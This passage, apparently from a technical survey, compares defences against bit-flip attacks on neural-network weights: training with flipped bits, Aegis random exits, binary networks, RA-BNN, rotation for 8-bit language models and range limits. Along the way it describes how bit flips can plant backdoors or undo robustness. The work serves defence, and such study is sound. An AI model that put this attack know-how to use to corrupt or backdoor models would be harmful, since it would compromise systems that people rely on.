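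Ordinary variation in the training images may have a different effect from worst-case changes. In a student project, *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) fitted networks with the extra exits of Aegis and trained those exits on images they had rotated, shifted, scaled, blurred or partly erased. They then tried to plant a backdoor with at most 50 bit flips. On a ResNet32 trained on MNIST, the attack success rate was 11.5% with the varied images and 34.9% without them. In the other three comparisons, the varied images lowered the rate by between two and five percentage points twice and raised it slightly once. Those rates were all between 10% and 16%, which left little room for improvement. The attack was also not adapted to the defence. The results justify testing such training further, but they do not support adversarial training, because none of the changes to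 the images were chosen to mislead the network.

### Flips that undo adversarial training

Bit flips can also remove the protection adversarial training gives against altered inputs. In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) trained four 8-bit image classifiers on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. In simulation, they then flipped bits to make the classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples again while preserving their accuracy on clean images. The attacker in this study can change both the weights in memory and the images the model receives.

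The robustness measure was the gap between the model's confidence in its first and second choices, divided by the size of the input and averaged over the images. A higher value means the images are harder to push into another class.

| Model and dataset | Flips | Clean accuracy before and after the flips | Robustness without adversarial training | Robustness with adversarial training | Robustness after the flips |
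|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 30 | 99.1%, 98.4% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
| FCN-2, MNIST | 49 | 89.4%, 89.0% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 71 | 79.8%, 78.9% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 101 | 72.6%, 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

The flips reduced robustness by 60% to 73%, which removed between 81% and 89% of the improvement from adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every model, so an operator who tested a damaged model only on ordinary images would probably not notice the damage. Testing it on adversarial images as well might reveal it, but Ghavami and colleagues did not try this.

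Ghavami and colleagues measured robustness indirectly, through the gap in confidence. A smaller gap makes a model easier to fool, but it does not give the share of adversarial images that the model gets wrong, and the study offers only a few example images to show such errors. They also did not attack ordinary networks for comparison, so their flip counts do not show whether adversarial training made the weights easier or harder to attack. Their results do show that the protection against altered inputs depends on the weights staying intact, so a developer who relies on adversarial training for that protection needs a separate defence for the memory that holds the model.

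The tests with chosen flips and the 2026 test with random faults all used image classifiers, most of them small, and none included a language model. The method would need changes to work on language models, because they read text as a sequence of separate units, called tokens, and nobody can shift a word by 1% as they can a pixel. Developers would first have to decide which changes to a text count as small, and the results from images do not show how training on such changes would affect the weights.

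## Does training on deliberately corrupted weights help?

Adversarial training on inputs does not protect the weights, so researchers have tried corrupting the weights during training. They flip some of the stored bits and adjust the model until it gives correct answers both with and without the flips. The early attempts by Rakin and colleagues achieved little. Later experiments flipped far more bits during training and also limited the size of the weights, and an image classifier trained this way was still about 85% accurate after 160 chosen flips.

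### Moving the objective from inputs to weights

In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues developed two versions of this training. They began with random flips, because chips use less energy at low voltage but their memory cells then start to fail at random. The random version minimizes the sum of two losses:

total loss = (loss with the clean weights) + (loss after each stored bit flips with probability p)

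The adversarial version replaces the random flips with the most harmful ones, up to a budget of k:

minimize over the weights w: the average of [the largest loss(w̃, x, y) over all copies w̃ of w with at most k flipped bits]

As before, x is an input and y is its correct label. The structure is the same as in adversarial training on inputs, with flipped bits instead of altered pixels. The second formula has no term for the clean weights, but in practice both versions use the clean and corrupted weights together in training. Training on corrupted weights alone is less stable and tends to lower ordinary accuracy.

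Each training step has four parts:

1. The program takes a batch of images and cuts back any weight that exceeds a fixed limit.
2. It converts the weights to integers, runs the batch through the quantized model and computes the gradient of the loss.
3. It flips bits in a copy of the integers, at random or by search, and computes a second gradient on the same images.
4. It adds the two gradients, uses the sum to adjust the clean weights, and discards the flipped copy.

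The flips therefore never enter the saved model. They only influence the direction in which training moves the weights.

Flipping bits from the first training step can stop the network from learning anything, so Stutz and colleagues started only after the loss on clean weights had fallen below a threshold. Adversarially chosen flips were harder to train on because they can make the loss 10 to 100 times as high as on clean weights. The researchers capped the gradients to limit the damage to the weights, but the outcome still depended heavily on the settings of the search for flips.

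### The cost of searching at every step

Training with random bit flips adds one more pass through the model, which roughly doubles the computation. Chosen flips require more computation because the program has to search for them again whenever the weights change. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, the standard search by Rakin and colleagues took one to two seconds per round with five flips allowed per round, so finding 160 flips takes 32 rounds. Stutz and colleagues' own search took 0.15 to 0.2 seconds per round however many bits it flipped, and they ran ten rounds at each training step.

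The researchers trained for 250 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which is about 98,000 steps if they used batches of 128 images, a common size. Over that many steps, the faster search would add roughly 41 to 54 hours, while the standard one would add between five and ten weeks. Running even the faster search once for every possible wrong label would have taken too much computation, so they picked one label at random at each step.

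*The Unlikely Hero* (2024), a paper on optical hardware for neural networks, also lists the overhead of retraining as a usual drawback of such defences. It describes training with noise as a way to smooth the loss landscape, so that moving the weights away from their trained values raises the loss less steeply. This approach is harder to apply to bit flips because they change some weights by a large amount. Flipping 1% of the bits at random introduces an error with slightly more power than the weights, whereas rounding the weights to 8-bit integers introduces an error with less than a thousandth of their power.

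### Why a limit on weight size helps

Weight clipping, the limit in the first part of the training step, provided much of the protection. Halving every weight also halves the scale of the layer, so a flip does the same damage relative to the other weights. The smaller errors in smaller weights therefore don't explain why clipping works.

Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit to how clipping interacts with the loss. Training rewards confident answers, which require a large gap between the score of the right class and the other scores. If no single weight can be large, many weights must contribute to that gap. Suppose a unit must reach a sum of 10 from inputs that all equal 1. It could use ten weights of 1 or 100 weights of 0.1. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by about the size of the largest weight in the layer, so one flip could lower the sum from 10 to about 9 in the first case,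 but only to about 9.9 in the second.

The researchers tested this explanation by training with a target probability of 90% for the correct class instead of 100%, which reduces the reward for confidence and so removes some of the pressure to use many weights. With 1% of the bits flipped at random, a CIFAR-10 network without clipping was 68% accurate. Limiting the weights to between −0.15 and 0.15 raised this to 87%, but adding the 90% target lowered it to 71%. Accuracy without bit errors differed by only about half a percentage point across the three networks, so the change in resistance cannot come from a generally worse model.

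Clipping also prevents outlier weights like those that Hector and colleagues found in one published VGG-11.

### Results against chosen flips

The main experiment used an 8-bit convolutional network with 5.5 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues attacked each version 80 times with full knowledge of its weights, varying the layers attacked and the search settings, and kept the worst result. Some attacks were designed only to raise the error, and others to make the network give every image the same label. The bit flips were simulated, and the attacker could flip any bit in the model, but at most one per weight.

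| Training | Clean accuracy | After 160 flips | After 320 flips | After 480 flips | After 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Clipping | 94.7% | 79.5% | 39.2% | 20.9% | 16.1% |
| Clipping and random flips | 94.6% | 85.3% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 94.5% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 44.9% | 22.6% |

Clipping alone accounts for most of the gain at 160 flips, and training on random flips adds most of the rest. Training on chosen flips is clearly better than training on random flips at only 320 flips, where the difference is about eight percentage points. It does slightly worse at 160 and 480 flips.

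The large benefit of random flips is surprising, because random noise on inputs generally gives little protection against adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues point to the amount of corruption. They trained with 2% of all bits flipped, or about 880,000 flips per step, including about 110,000 in the most significant bits. The attacker could flip at most 640 bits. A network that works despite so much random damage is unlikely to fail from a few hundred flips, even especially harmful ones.

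The flips in training have to change from step to step. Stutz and colleagues tried training on a fixed pattern covering 2.5% of the bits, as a defender might after mapping the weak memory cells of a particular machine. The network was 92.6% accurate when those bits flipped, but only 38.4% accurate when the same share of bits flipped elsewhere. In a version without clipping, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.9% when fewer of the bits in the pattern flipped, because the network had come to depend on the exact pattern.

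Results on other image datasets were less consistent. Training on chosen flips helped most on MNIST. After 240 flips, a network trained with clipping alone was 9.9% accurate, and training on random flips raised this only to 18.8%. Training on chosen flips raised it to 58.3%, or 68.8% when the search aimed at a random wrong label at each step. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the best network's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 47.1% after 80 flips and 38.9% after 160. After 240, every version was below 4%. Training on random flips also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by about five percentage points compared with clipping alone.

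The gains on CIFAR-10 matter in practice because 160 flips is far more than most published Rowhammer attacks on neural networks have used; DeepHammer, for example, made at most 24. But the tests measured only overall accuracy and the share of images that kept their correct label. An attacker can plant a backdoor while leaving both almost unchanged, and these results do not show how many flips a backdoor would take.

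The networks also had no high-precision tensors, because the researchers converted everything to integers, including biases and normalization weights. Training with bit flips in integers does not prepare a model for flips in the 32-bit floats that many deployed models keep.

### Why an earlier study found no benefit

Stutz and colleagues report that He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, concluded that training on adversarial bit flips was not a promising defence and recommended storing the weights in fewer bits instead. The two studies differ in their networks, training and measure of success, so their findings may not contradict each other.

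He and colleagues evaluated their recommended defence on ResNet-20 and VGG-11 with CIFAR-10 images. They used the standard search and counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 11%. That threshold is low enough to hide a real benefit. In the table above, training on chosen flips instead of using clipping alone raises accuracy after 320 flips from 39.2% to 73.8%. After 640 flips, both of the networks in that comparison are close to useless, so counting the flips needed to reach 11% would show a much smaller difference between them.

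The design of the network matters even more. ResNet-20 and many other classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output using averages recorded during training. Stutz and colleagues used group normalization, which computes the averages afresh for every image. When they trained a clipped network with batch normalization and ran the standard search against it, 160 flips reduced its accuracy to 10.5%. The same network with group normalization kept 85.2%. The search did not change the normalization parameters. The difference probably arises because flipped weights shift a layer's outputs, so averages recorded before the attack no longer fit, while fresh averages partly correct the shift.

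This result suggests that a defence could fail on one group's networks and work on the other's without either group having made a mistake. The training also differed in the number of flipped bits, with one in the 2019 experiment by Rakin and colleagues and 160 for the successful CIFAR-10 network.

The experiments by Stutz and colleagues show that training on flipped bits can help when combined with clipping and a suitable form of normalization. They therefore do not overturn the negative result for ordinary networks. Their main comparison does not include a network trained on chosen flips without clipping, so it cannot show how much training on those flips would help alone. A developer with an existing batch-normalized model would probably have to change its design and retrain it to get similar protection.

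### Aegis: extra exits trained on a corrupted copy

Retraining a large model can be too expensive, and a company that bought or downloaded the model may not have the training data. Aegis, the 2023 defence by Wang and colleagues, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only the small classifiers it adds. It also addresses attacks that make the model misclassify chosen inputs or that plant backdoors, which the accuracy tests above do not cover.

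Preparation starts with attaching a classifier to each of many inner layers. Each classifier has just one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, and predicts an image's class from the features at that depth. Training these classifiers was 3.2 to 8.2 times as fast as training the whole network.

To make the exits more resistant, Wang and colleagues simulate an attack. They copy the original network, rank its bits by gradient size and flip the highest-ranked ones. They then rank the bits again on the altered copy, because earlier flips change which bits matter, and repeat this up to a fixed number of rounds. Each training image passes through both networks, and each exit learns to produce the correct label from both the clean and the corrupted features at its layer. Like Stutz and colleagues, they train with a flipped copy, but they prepare it before the exits start training instead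 of searching for bits to flip at every step.

For each input, the program randomly picks three to five exits and checks them from shallowest to deepest. It stops at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, set between 80% and 95% depending on the model and dataset. If none passes, it uses the deepest one's answer. An attacker who flips bits in one layer therefore cannot know whether an input will reach that layer.

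In the older design with fixed exits, more than 75% of images in a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100 left the network at only three exits, so an adaptive attacker could concentrate on those.

Wang and colleagues tested each part of the defence against ProFlip, a backdoor attack that can flip bits in any layer. The figures below are attack success rates with 50 flips allowed, averaged over the eight combinations of two networks and four image collections. The adaptive attacker includes every exit in its search.

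| Defence | Original ProFlip | Adaptive ProFlip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Fixed exits | 53% | 75% |
| Random exits | 29% | 46% |
| Random exits trained on the corrupted copy | 22% | 37% |

Choosing exits at random accounted for most of Aegis's effect. Training on the corrupted copy lowered the adaptive attack's success rate by another nine percentage points on average, and by 4 to 18 points in individual cases, which is evidence that the training helps.

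When training Aegis, Wang and colleagues flip bits only in the copy of the original network, so the exits are not trained to tolerate flips in their own weights. An adaptive version of TBT, another backdoor attack, targets the last layer of every exit and succeeded in 27% to 58% of cases against Aegis, compared with 10% to 36% for the original version. In the worst case, a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, Aegis only reduced the success rate from 71% to 58%.

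Wang and colleagues designed Aegis against targeted attacks, but they also tested it against the standard search, which tries to ruin accuracy altogether. In six of the eight cases, Aegis raised the number of flips needed by a factor of two to five. The other two gains were much larger, from 7 to 269 flips for a ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 and from 117 to 3,068 for a VGG16 on STL-10, another collection of photographs. Aegis keeps the original weights, so these comparisons should suffer less from the variation between training runs that makes other flip counts hard to interpret.

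Both networks in the study were quantized convolutional classifiers. Wang and colleagues expected Aegis to work for floating-point models but left testing this to later work. The single-flip backdoor that Li and colleagues presented two years later attacks floating-point models. Applying Aegis to language models would be a larger step, because they use the transformer architecture and produce text one token at a time, so a random choice of exit would affect every token in an answer. The results on image classifiers do not show how much this would harm the text or the defence.

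### A replication on easier images

Saragih and colleagues rebuilt Aegis in 2024 and tested it under different conditions. They attached exits to a ResNet32 and a VGG16 trained on MNIST, and to another of each trained on CIFAR-10, then trained all the exits on MNIST digits. The exits on the CIFAR-10 networks therefore had to recognize digits using features learned from photographs.

The table compares exits trained with and without the corrupted copy on three measures. The first uses ProFlip in its original form, with a limit of 50 flips. The second uses test digits that were rotated, blurred or otherwise disturbed. The third uses adversarial examples in which each pixel may change by up to 0.1. In every cell, the first figure is without the corrupted copy and the second is with it.

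| Network and first training data | ProFlip success rate | Accuracy on disturbed digits | Accuracy on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, MNIST | 34.9%, 22.4% | 65.4%, 78.1% | 59.0%, 86.0% |
| VGG16, MNIST | 11.6%, 14.5% | 79.9%, 75.1% | 70.0%, 76.4% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 14.9%, 13.4% | 70.3%, 60.6% | 49.3%, 24.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 15.2%, 14.4% | 46.8%, 40.6% | 19.9%, 12.3% |

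Training on the corrupted copy clearly reduced the attack's success in one network, made almost no difference in two others, and slightly helped the attacker in the fourth. Ordinary variation in the training images gave a lower success rate than the corrupted copy in all four. Although the attack was weak against most of these networks, much of the benefit may come from varied training in general rather than from simulating bit flips.

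Saragih and colleagues also conclude that this training makes a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Their figures for adversarial examples support this only for the two networks first trained on CIFAR-10. Both networks trained on MNIST did better with the corrupted copy. Adding exits lowered accuracy more consistently. On the same adversarial MNIST digits, the original networks without exits were 94.7% and 93.3% accurate, higher than either version with exits.

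The most important finding for an adaptive attacker is that the random exits let many MNIST images leave the network early instead of spreading them evenly over the layers, particularly in the ResNet32. This happens because the program stops at the first exit confident enough to pass the threshold, and digits are so easy to recognize that even shallow exits often pass. If a network had 15 exits and all of them were always confident enough, drawing three at random would send about 74% of images out through the first five.

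An attacker who knows what kind of images the model handles could therefore aim at the early layers, though Saragih and colleagues did not test such an attack. The finding is consistent with a warning from Wang and colleagues that a poorly chosen confidence threshold or number of exits sends most inputs through the shallow exits and gives an adaptive attacker a target. They tuned both settings separately for each model and dataset. A developer who uses Aegis would have to check how the model's real inputs are spread over the exits, and check again when that data changes.

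## Can weights be stored so that no single bit matters much?

Training on flipped bits prepares a network for large errors in its weights. Developers can also make the errors smaller by storing the weights so that no single bit has much influence. The most extreme version is a binary network, which has only one bit per weight. Less extreme methods keep 8-bit weights but change their values, or the values they multiply, so that a flip has less effect on the output.

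### What a flip does to a one-bit weight

In a binary network, every weight in a layer equals either +a or −a. The stored bit gives the sign, and a is one value for the whole layer, typically the average size of the weights it replaces. A flip turns +a into −a or the reverse, so

change in a binary weight = 2a

In an 8-bit layer, flipping the top bit moves the stored integer by 128 steps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a weight that goes from 85 to −43. In real values, that is

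change in an 8-bit weight = 128 × (largest weight ÷ 127)

This change is slightly larger than the largest weight in the layer, however small the flipped weight was. The weight of 0.05 in the earlier example changed by 1.28, about 26 times its size. If the same layer were binary with a = 0.05, a flip would change a weight by 0.10, or twice its size. The attacker could still choose which weight to flip, but could not change it by more than that.

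Four-bit weights do not have this advantage. The top bit of a 4-bit integer counts for 8 steps, and each step is the layer's largest weight divided by 7, so flipping that bit again changes the weight by slightly more than the largest weight. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RA-BNN*, attacked 8-bit and 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10. Going from 8 bits to 4 raised the number of flips needed from 17 to 30 for a ResNet-18 but lowered it from 34 to 26 for a small VGG network.

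### Binarization-aware training

Rounding a finished network to one bit per weight discards the sizes of its weights and usually ruins it, so developers train the network for this format. In binarization-aware training, the program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. At each step it makes a binary network by setting each weight to +a or −a according to the sign of its copy, where a is a single value for each layer. It then runs a batch of images through the binary network and uses the gradient to adjust the copies. When enough small adjustments carry a copy across zero, its stored bit changes. The sign function is flat except for its jump at zero, so its gradient is almost always zero, and the program uses the gradient of a smoother function instead. After training, the developer saves only the bits and each layer's value of a.

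In 2020, He and colleagues proposed this training as a defence. They reported that, with the defence, the standard search needed 19.3 times as many flips to push ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. Abumandour and colleagues give averages of 28 flips for ResNet-20 without the defence and 541 with it. The VGG-11 figure is harder to interpret because Hector and colleagues found that the number of flips needed varies widely between undefended copies of VGG-11.

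Later tests found smaller gains. In the table, the averages after the first row come from T-BFA, the targeted attack by Rakin and colleagues. The counts given as the lowest of three attempts come from the RA-BNN paper. All the networks classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Attack | Count | Flips with 8-bit weights | Flips with binary weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Standard search | Average | 28 | 541 |
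| ResNet-20 | Standard search | Lowest of three | 20 | 89 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard search | Lowest of three | 17 | 157 |
| VGG-Small | Standard search | Lowest of three | 34 | 48 |
| ResNet-20 | Every image to one class | Average | 5.2 | 35.5 |
| ResNet-20 | One class redirected | Average | 4.4 | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | Every image to one class | Lowest of three | 20 | 145 |
| VGG-Small | Every image to one class | Lowest of three | 28 | 67 |

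Binary weights helped in every row, by factors ranging from 1.4 to 19. For the binary ResNet-20, T-BFA needed an average of 35.5 flips, about a fifteenth of the 541 that the other attack needed. Both attacks made the classifier equally useless, because giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label leaves accuracy at 10%, the share of images in that class. The two binary networks were probably different copies, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, much of the binary network's apparent strength seems to have come from a search that was inefficient against it.

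Binarization reduces weight storage to an eighth. Its effect on clean accuracy depends on the network. In the T-BFA test, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.24% for ResNet-20. In the RA-BNN tests, it fell from 93.47% to 92.30% for VGG-Small and hardly changed for ResNet-18. The method also leaves high-precision tensors exposed, because converting them to one bit would lower accuracy too much.

### Piecewise clustering and weight reconstruction

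He and colleagues also proposed a milder version, piecewise clustering, which keeps 8-bit weights. *ZeBRA* (2021), a paper on an attack that needs no data, gives the reason for it. The standard search tends to flip the top bits of small weights, which then become very large. Piecewise clustering discourages small weights by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (spread of the positive weights around their average + spread of the negative weights around theirs)

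The penalty covers every layer, and λ sets its strength. As training reduces the spread, the weights in a layer gather around two values, one positive and one negative. If they all reached exactly +c or −c, the stored integers would be 127 and −127. Flipping the top bit of 127 gives −1, so the weight would drop from c to almost zero, a change of about c, compared with 2c for a flip in a binary network. Real weights keep some spread, so the largest ones still increase the scale, and a flip changes a weight by more than this.

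Tests of piecewise clustering have given mixed results. In the RA-BNN paper's comparison, it raised the number of bit flips the standard search needed on ResNet-20 from 20 to 42. Against T-BFA, it made almost no difference when the attacker sent every image to one class (5.6 flips instead of 5.2). Redirecting a single class took fewer flips than on the ordinary network (3.0 instead of 4.4), but more when the attacker also tried to preserve accuracy on the other classes (8.6 instead of 3.6). Differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs.

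*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), which introduced TA-LBF, reports more favourable results. Piecewise clustering raised the number of bit flips needed by every attack in the paper's comparison, and one backdoor attack succeeded only 52.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 92.16% to 91.01%. However, *ZeBRA* reports that its attack did better than the standard search against a clustered ResNet-20, so flip counts from the standard search overstate the protection.

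Weight reconstruction, a 2020 method by Li, Rakin and colleagues, recomputes small groups of weights as the model runs, before they are used. This shrinks the change caused by a flip or spreads it over neighbouring weights. For example, an error of 1.28 spread evenly over eight weights would change each by 0.16. Those weights multiply different inputs, so their errors can partly cancel in the unit's sum. In the RA-BNN paper's comparison, the method raised the number of flips needed to attack ResNet-20 to 79, but clean accuracy was 88.79%, about three points below the undefended network. Binary weights give roughly the same protection and lose about as much accuracy, with one eighth of the storage. Abumandour and colleagues point out that weight reconstruction also relies on the assumption that biases and normalization parameters are too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely.

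### RA-BNN: binary activations in a wider network

A layer's outputs, called activations, can also be binary. Each unit then outputs one of two values, depending on whether its sum is above or below a threshold. On ResNet-20, Rakin and colleagues needed 1,080 flips to reduce a network with binary weights and activations to chance accuracy, compared with 89 when only the weights were binary, but clean accuracy fell from 89.01% to 82.33%. Much of the added resistance probably arises because a flipped weight affects the next layer only if it pushes a sum across the threshold.

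RA-BNN recovers most of this loss by making the network wider, with more channels (parallel sets of features) in each layer. Tripling the width of every layer would also work, but it would make the model nine times as large. RA-BNN instead learns where to add channels during training. Each possible channel has an on-off switch, which training adjusts together with the weights. A smooth function replaces the switch so that training has a gradient to follow. When a switch turns on for the first time, the network gains a channel. Once the growth levels off, RA-BNN fixes the structure and retrains the weights.

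Widening a network gives little protection on its own. Attacking an 8-bit ResNet-20 took 28 bit flips at normal width and 36 at four times the width. Widening helped much more when combined with binary weights and activations, as the comparison for ResNet-20 shows. Sizes are relative to the network with binary weights.

| Version of ResNet-20 | Relative size | Clean accuracy | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
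| Ordinary 8-bit | 8 | 91.71% | 20 |
| Piecewise clustering | 8 | 90.02% | 42 |
| Larger 8-bit network | 16 | 93.7% | 49 |
| Weight reconstruction | 8 | 88.79% | 79 |
| Binary weights | 1 | 89.01% | 89 |
| RA-BNN | 7 | 90.18% | 1,150 |

Larger networks withstood more flips. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 flips chosen by the standard search lowered the accuracy of an RA-BNN version of VGG-Small from 91.75% to 80.39%. On ImageNet, 5,000 flips lowered RA-BNN's accuracy from 60.9% to 37.1%, whereas 13 were enough to ruin the 8-bit network. Before any flips, though, the RA-BNN network was about eight points less accurate on ImageNet than the 8-bit network, which scored 69.1%.

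Rakin and colleagues claim that RA-BNN completely defeats the attack because, they say, no attacker could flip 5,000 bits. In an earlier experiment, 91 flips took about 95 hours, and at that rate 5,000 would take around seven months. Their own results do not fully support the claim, since ResNet-20 failed after 1,150 flips, and ResNet-18 failed after 4,230 when the attacker sent every image to one class. The time needed also depends on the machine. At 100 seconds per flip, a rate within the range Wang and colleagues measured, 1,150 flips would take 32 hours and 5,000 less than six days. Finding a weak memory cell for each of so many exact bits may be a greater obstacle than time.

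The tests may also understate the damage an attacker could do. In a network with binary activations, as in binarization-aware training, the true gradient is almost always zero, so the search ranks bits by an approximation. A search designed for such networks might find more damaging bits. The study used only the standard search and the T-BFA version that sends every image to one class, and did not test a backdoor attack.

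### Rotated Robustness for language models

Retraining a large language model with one-bit weights would be expensive and could harm its quality. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) instead modify an existing 8-bit model without training it. Their method targets the unusually large activations in certain channels of language models, which amplify the effect of a flipped bit.

A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, called activations, so a bit flip that changes a weight by Δ changes the output by Δ times the activation that weight multiplies. In one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model, one channel had activations of about 6, while those in neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip could therefore change the output at least 30 times as much on that channel as on most of its neighbours.

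Liu and Chen found this channel by tracing failures caused by random bit flips. In each of 500 trials, they flipped 0.03% of the bits in the model's linear layers and measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text. A perfect model would score 1, but perplexity exceeded 100 in 26 trials. In the failures they traced, flipping a single bit was enough to cause the collapse. They also identified such bits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2-7B. In all three models, the affected weight multiplied a channel among the largest 0.3% in its layer.

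#### Why the output stays the same

The defence spreads each large activation over many channels. It does this with a rotation, a matrix Q whose transpose reverses it, so that Q × Qᵀ leaves any vector unchanged. If X holds the activations and W the weights, then

X × W = (X × Q) × (Qᵀ × W)

The developer computes Qᵀ × W once and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, the program applies Q to the activations. The two changes cancel, so the layer gives the same output.

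The basic operation mixes two channels, replacing the values p and q with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. For example, activations of 6 and 0.2 with weights of 0.05 and 0.1 give an output of 6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32. Mixing both pairs gives activations of about 4.38 and 4.10 and weights of about 0.106 and −0.035, and the output is still 0.32. The largest activation falls from 6 to 4.38, so a change of 1.28 in the weight it multiplies now shifts the output by 5.6 instead of 7.7.

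Each further round of mixing doubles the number of channels that share a large value and divides the size of each share by √2. After ten rounds, 1,024 channels share the original 6, and each carries about 0.19, which is no larger than an ordinary activation in that layer. Liu and Chen measure the channels on sample text beforehand and give the largest ones the most rounds. They do not guarantee that every activation shrinks, because shares from different channels can add up.

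The equality holds for exact arithmetic. The program has to round the rotated weights to 8 bits again, which introduces small differences.

#### Results and cost

Liu and Chen ran the standard search separately on each protected and unprotected model, up to 100 flips. On the eight undefended language models, perplexity passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With Rotated Robustness, OPT-125M lasted 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted 99. Perplexity stayed below 100 on the other six models. Llama 2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 after 100 flips, compared with 5.18 for the undamaged original. FaR, a defence that reroutes vulnerable connections without retraining, failed within 46 flips on every model.

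Much of this benefit comes from rotation in general. Liu and Chen also tested QuaRot, a rotation method that other researchers had designed to make quantization more accurate. It also kept the five largest models below the limit for all 100 flips. Liu and Chen's method did better on the three smallest models. For example, OPT-125M lasted 79 flips instead of 40. Their method also slowed the models less on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor. Reading a prompt took 5.2% to 14.1% longer than without a defence, compared with 13.9% to 68.2% for QuaRot, and producing each new token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer. The extra data increased storage by at most 0.6%.

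The choice of channels matters. When Liu and Chen kept the same amount of mixing but assigned channels to it at random, Llama 2-7B's perplexity reached 181,000 after 100 flips. Small models were also sensitive to the amount of mixing. SmolLM2-360M's perplexity stayed at 33 after 100 flips with the setting Liu and Chen chose, but exceeded 1,000 after 50 flips with the lighter setting they used for larger models.

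#### Tests against an attacker who knows the rotation

Liu and Chen took one disastrous bit flip from each of three undefended models. They then calculated how many stored bits a white-box attacker who knows the rotation would have to change in a protected model to cause the same disturbance.

| Model | Perplexity before and after one flip, undefended | Bits with FaR | Bits with QuaRot | Bits with Rotated Robustness |
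|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17, 2,480 | 1 | 2,714 | 1,906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13, 428,000 | 6 | 12,341 | 6,133 |
| Llama 2-7B | 5.18, 21,800 | 6 | 12,264 | 12,197 |

These numbers are large because the rotation spreads the effect of one original weight over hundreds or thousands of stored ones. But an adaptive attacker has no reason to recreate an old flip when new ones might work better, and Liu and Chen say the figures are not a lower limit for every attack. For example, the standard search used the gradients of the rotated model and broke OPT-125M with 79 flips, far fewer than 1,906. Its flip counts are therefore the better measure of the defence, but for the larger models they show only that 100 flips were not enough.

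The experiments measured general damage to the model's language and its scores on multiple-choice tests. They did not include attacks that plant backdoors, force chosen false answers or remove safety training. Liu and Chen also limited the attacker to the 8-bit weights of linear layers. The attacker could not change normalization weights, scales, word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) or the stored description of the rotation, though a real machine may keep these in the same memory.

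### Range restriction

Range restriction limits the activations that the weights produce and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Ranger, which Chen, Li and Pattabiraman presented in 2021, records the largest value that each activation layer produces on part of the training data. While the model runs, the program reduces any larger value to that limit. If a flipped bit in a floating-point weight produces an activation of 10³⁷ in a layer that normally stays below 6, the next layer receives 6, which is still wrong but no longer overwhelms every other term in the sum.

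Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger against CoarseHammer, their attack on high-precision tensors. They set Ranger's limits from 20% of the training data and repeated their simulated attacks on six convolutional networks with the same flips. Ranger did not change the attack success rate (here, the share of runs that reached chance accuracy within 32 flips) for any network.

The quantized networks already had almost the same protection that Ranger provides. Integer arithmetic clips each layer's output to the range that 8 bits can represent, and developers set that range from sample inputs. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were exactly the ends of this range. A flip in a high bit of a bias pushes a whole channel to one end of the range for every input, and Ranger leaves that value unchanged because it is within the limits.

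Abumandour and colleagues then tried stricter limits, with a separate range for each channel after every operation. The attack still succeeded in 96.8% to 100% of runs on five networks. The success rate fell noticeably only on ResNet50, from 89.8% to 66.5%. Even a tight range lets an attacker hold a channel at its highest normal value on every image, which removes the information the channel would otherwise carry.

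These tests covered only quantized networks and an attack meant to ruin accuracy. Range restriction can help more in a floating-point model, where a single flip can produce an enormous value. It might also hinder the OneFlip backdoor, whose trigger depends on an unusually high activation, but an attacker who knew the limits could look for a trigger that stays within them.

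## Does guarding the most vulnerable bits stop an attack?

A defender can also leave the weights as they are and guard only the bits that an attacker would choose to flip. This would add little overhead if those bits were few and easy to list. Tests so far suggest that it makes an attacker flip more bits but seldom stops the attack, because a large model has many other bits that do almost as much damage when flipped.

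### How a defender ranks bits

To find the vulnerable bits, a defender runs the attacker's own gradient search on a copy of the model. One run finds only one damaging set, so Zhou and colleagues repeat the search to prepare DNN-Defender, their memory defence:

1. The program flips bits in the copy until its accuracy falls to about the level of guessing.
2. It records those bits and restores the copy.
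3. It searches again, skipping every bit already on the list.
4. It repeats the search until the list is as long as the defender can afford to protect.

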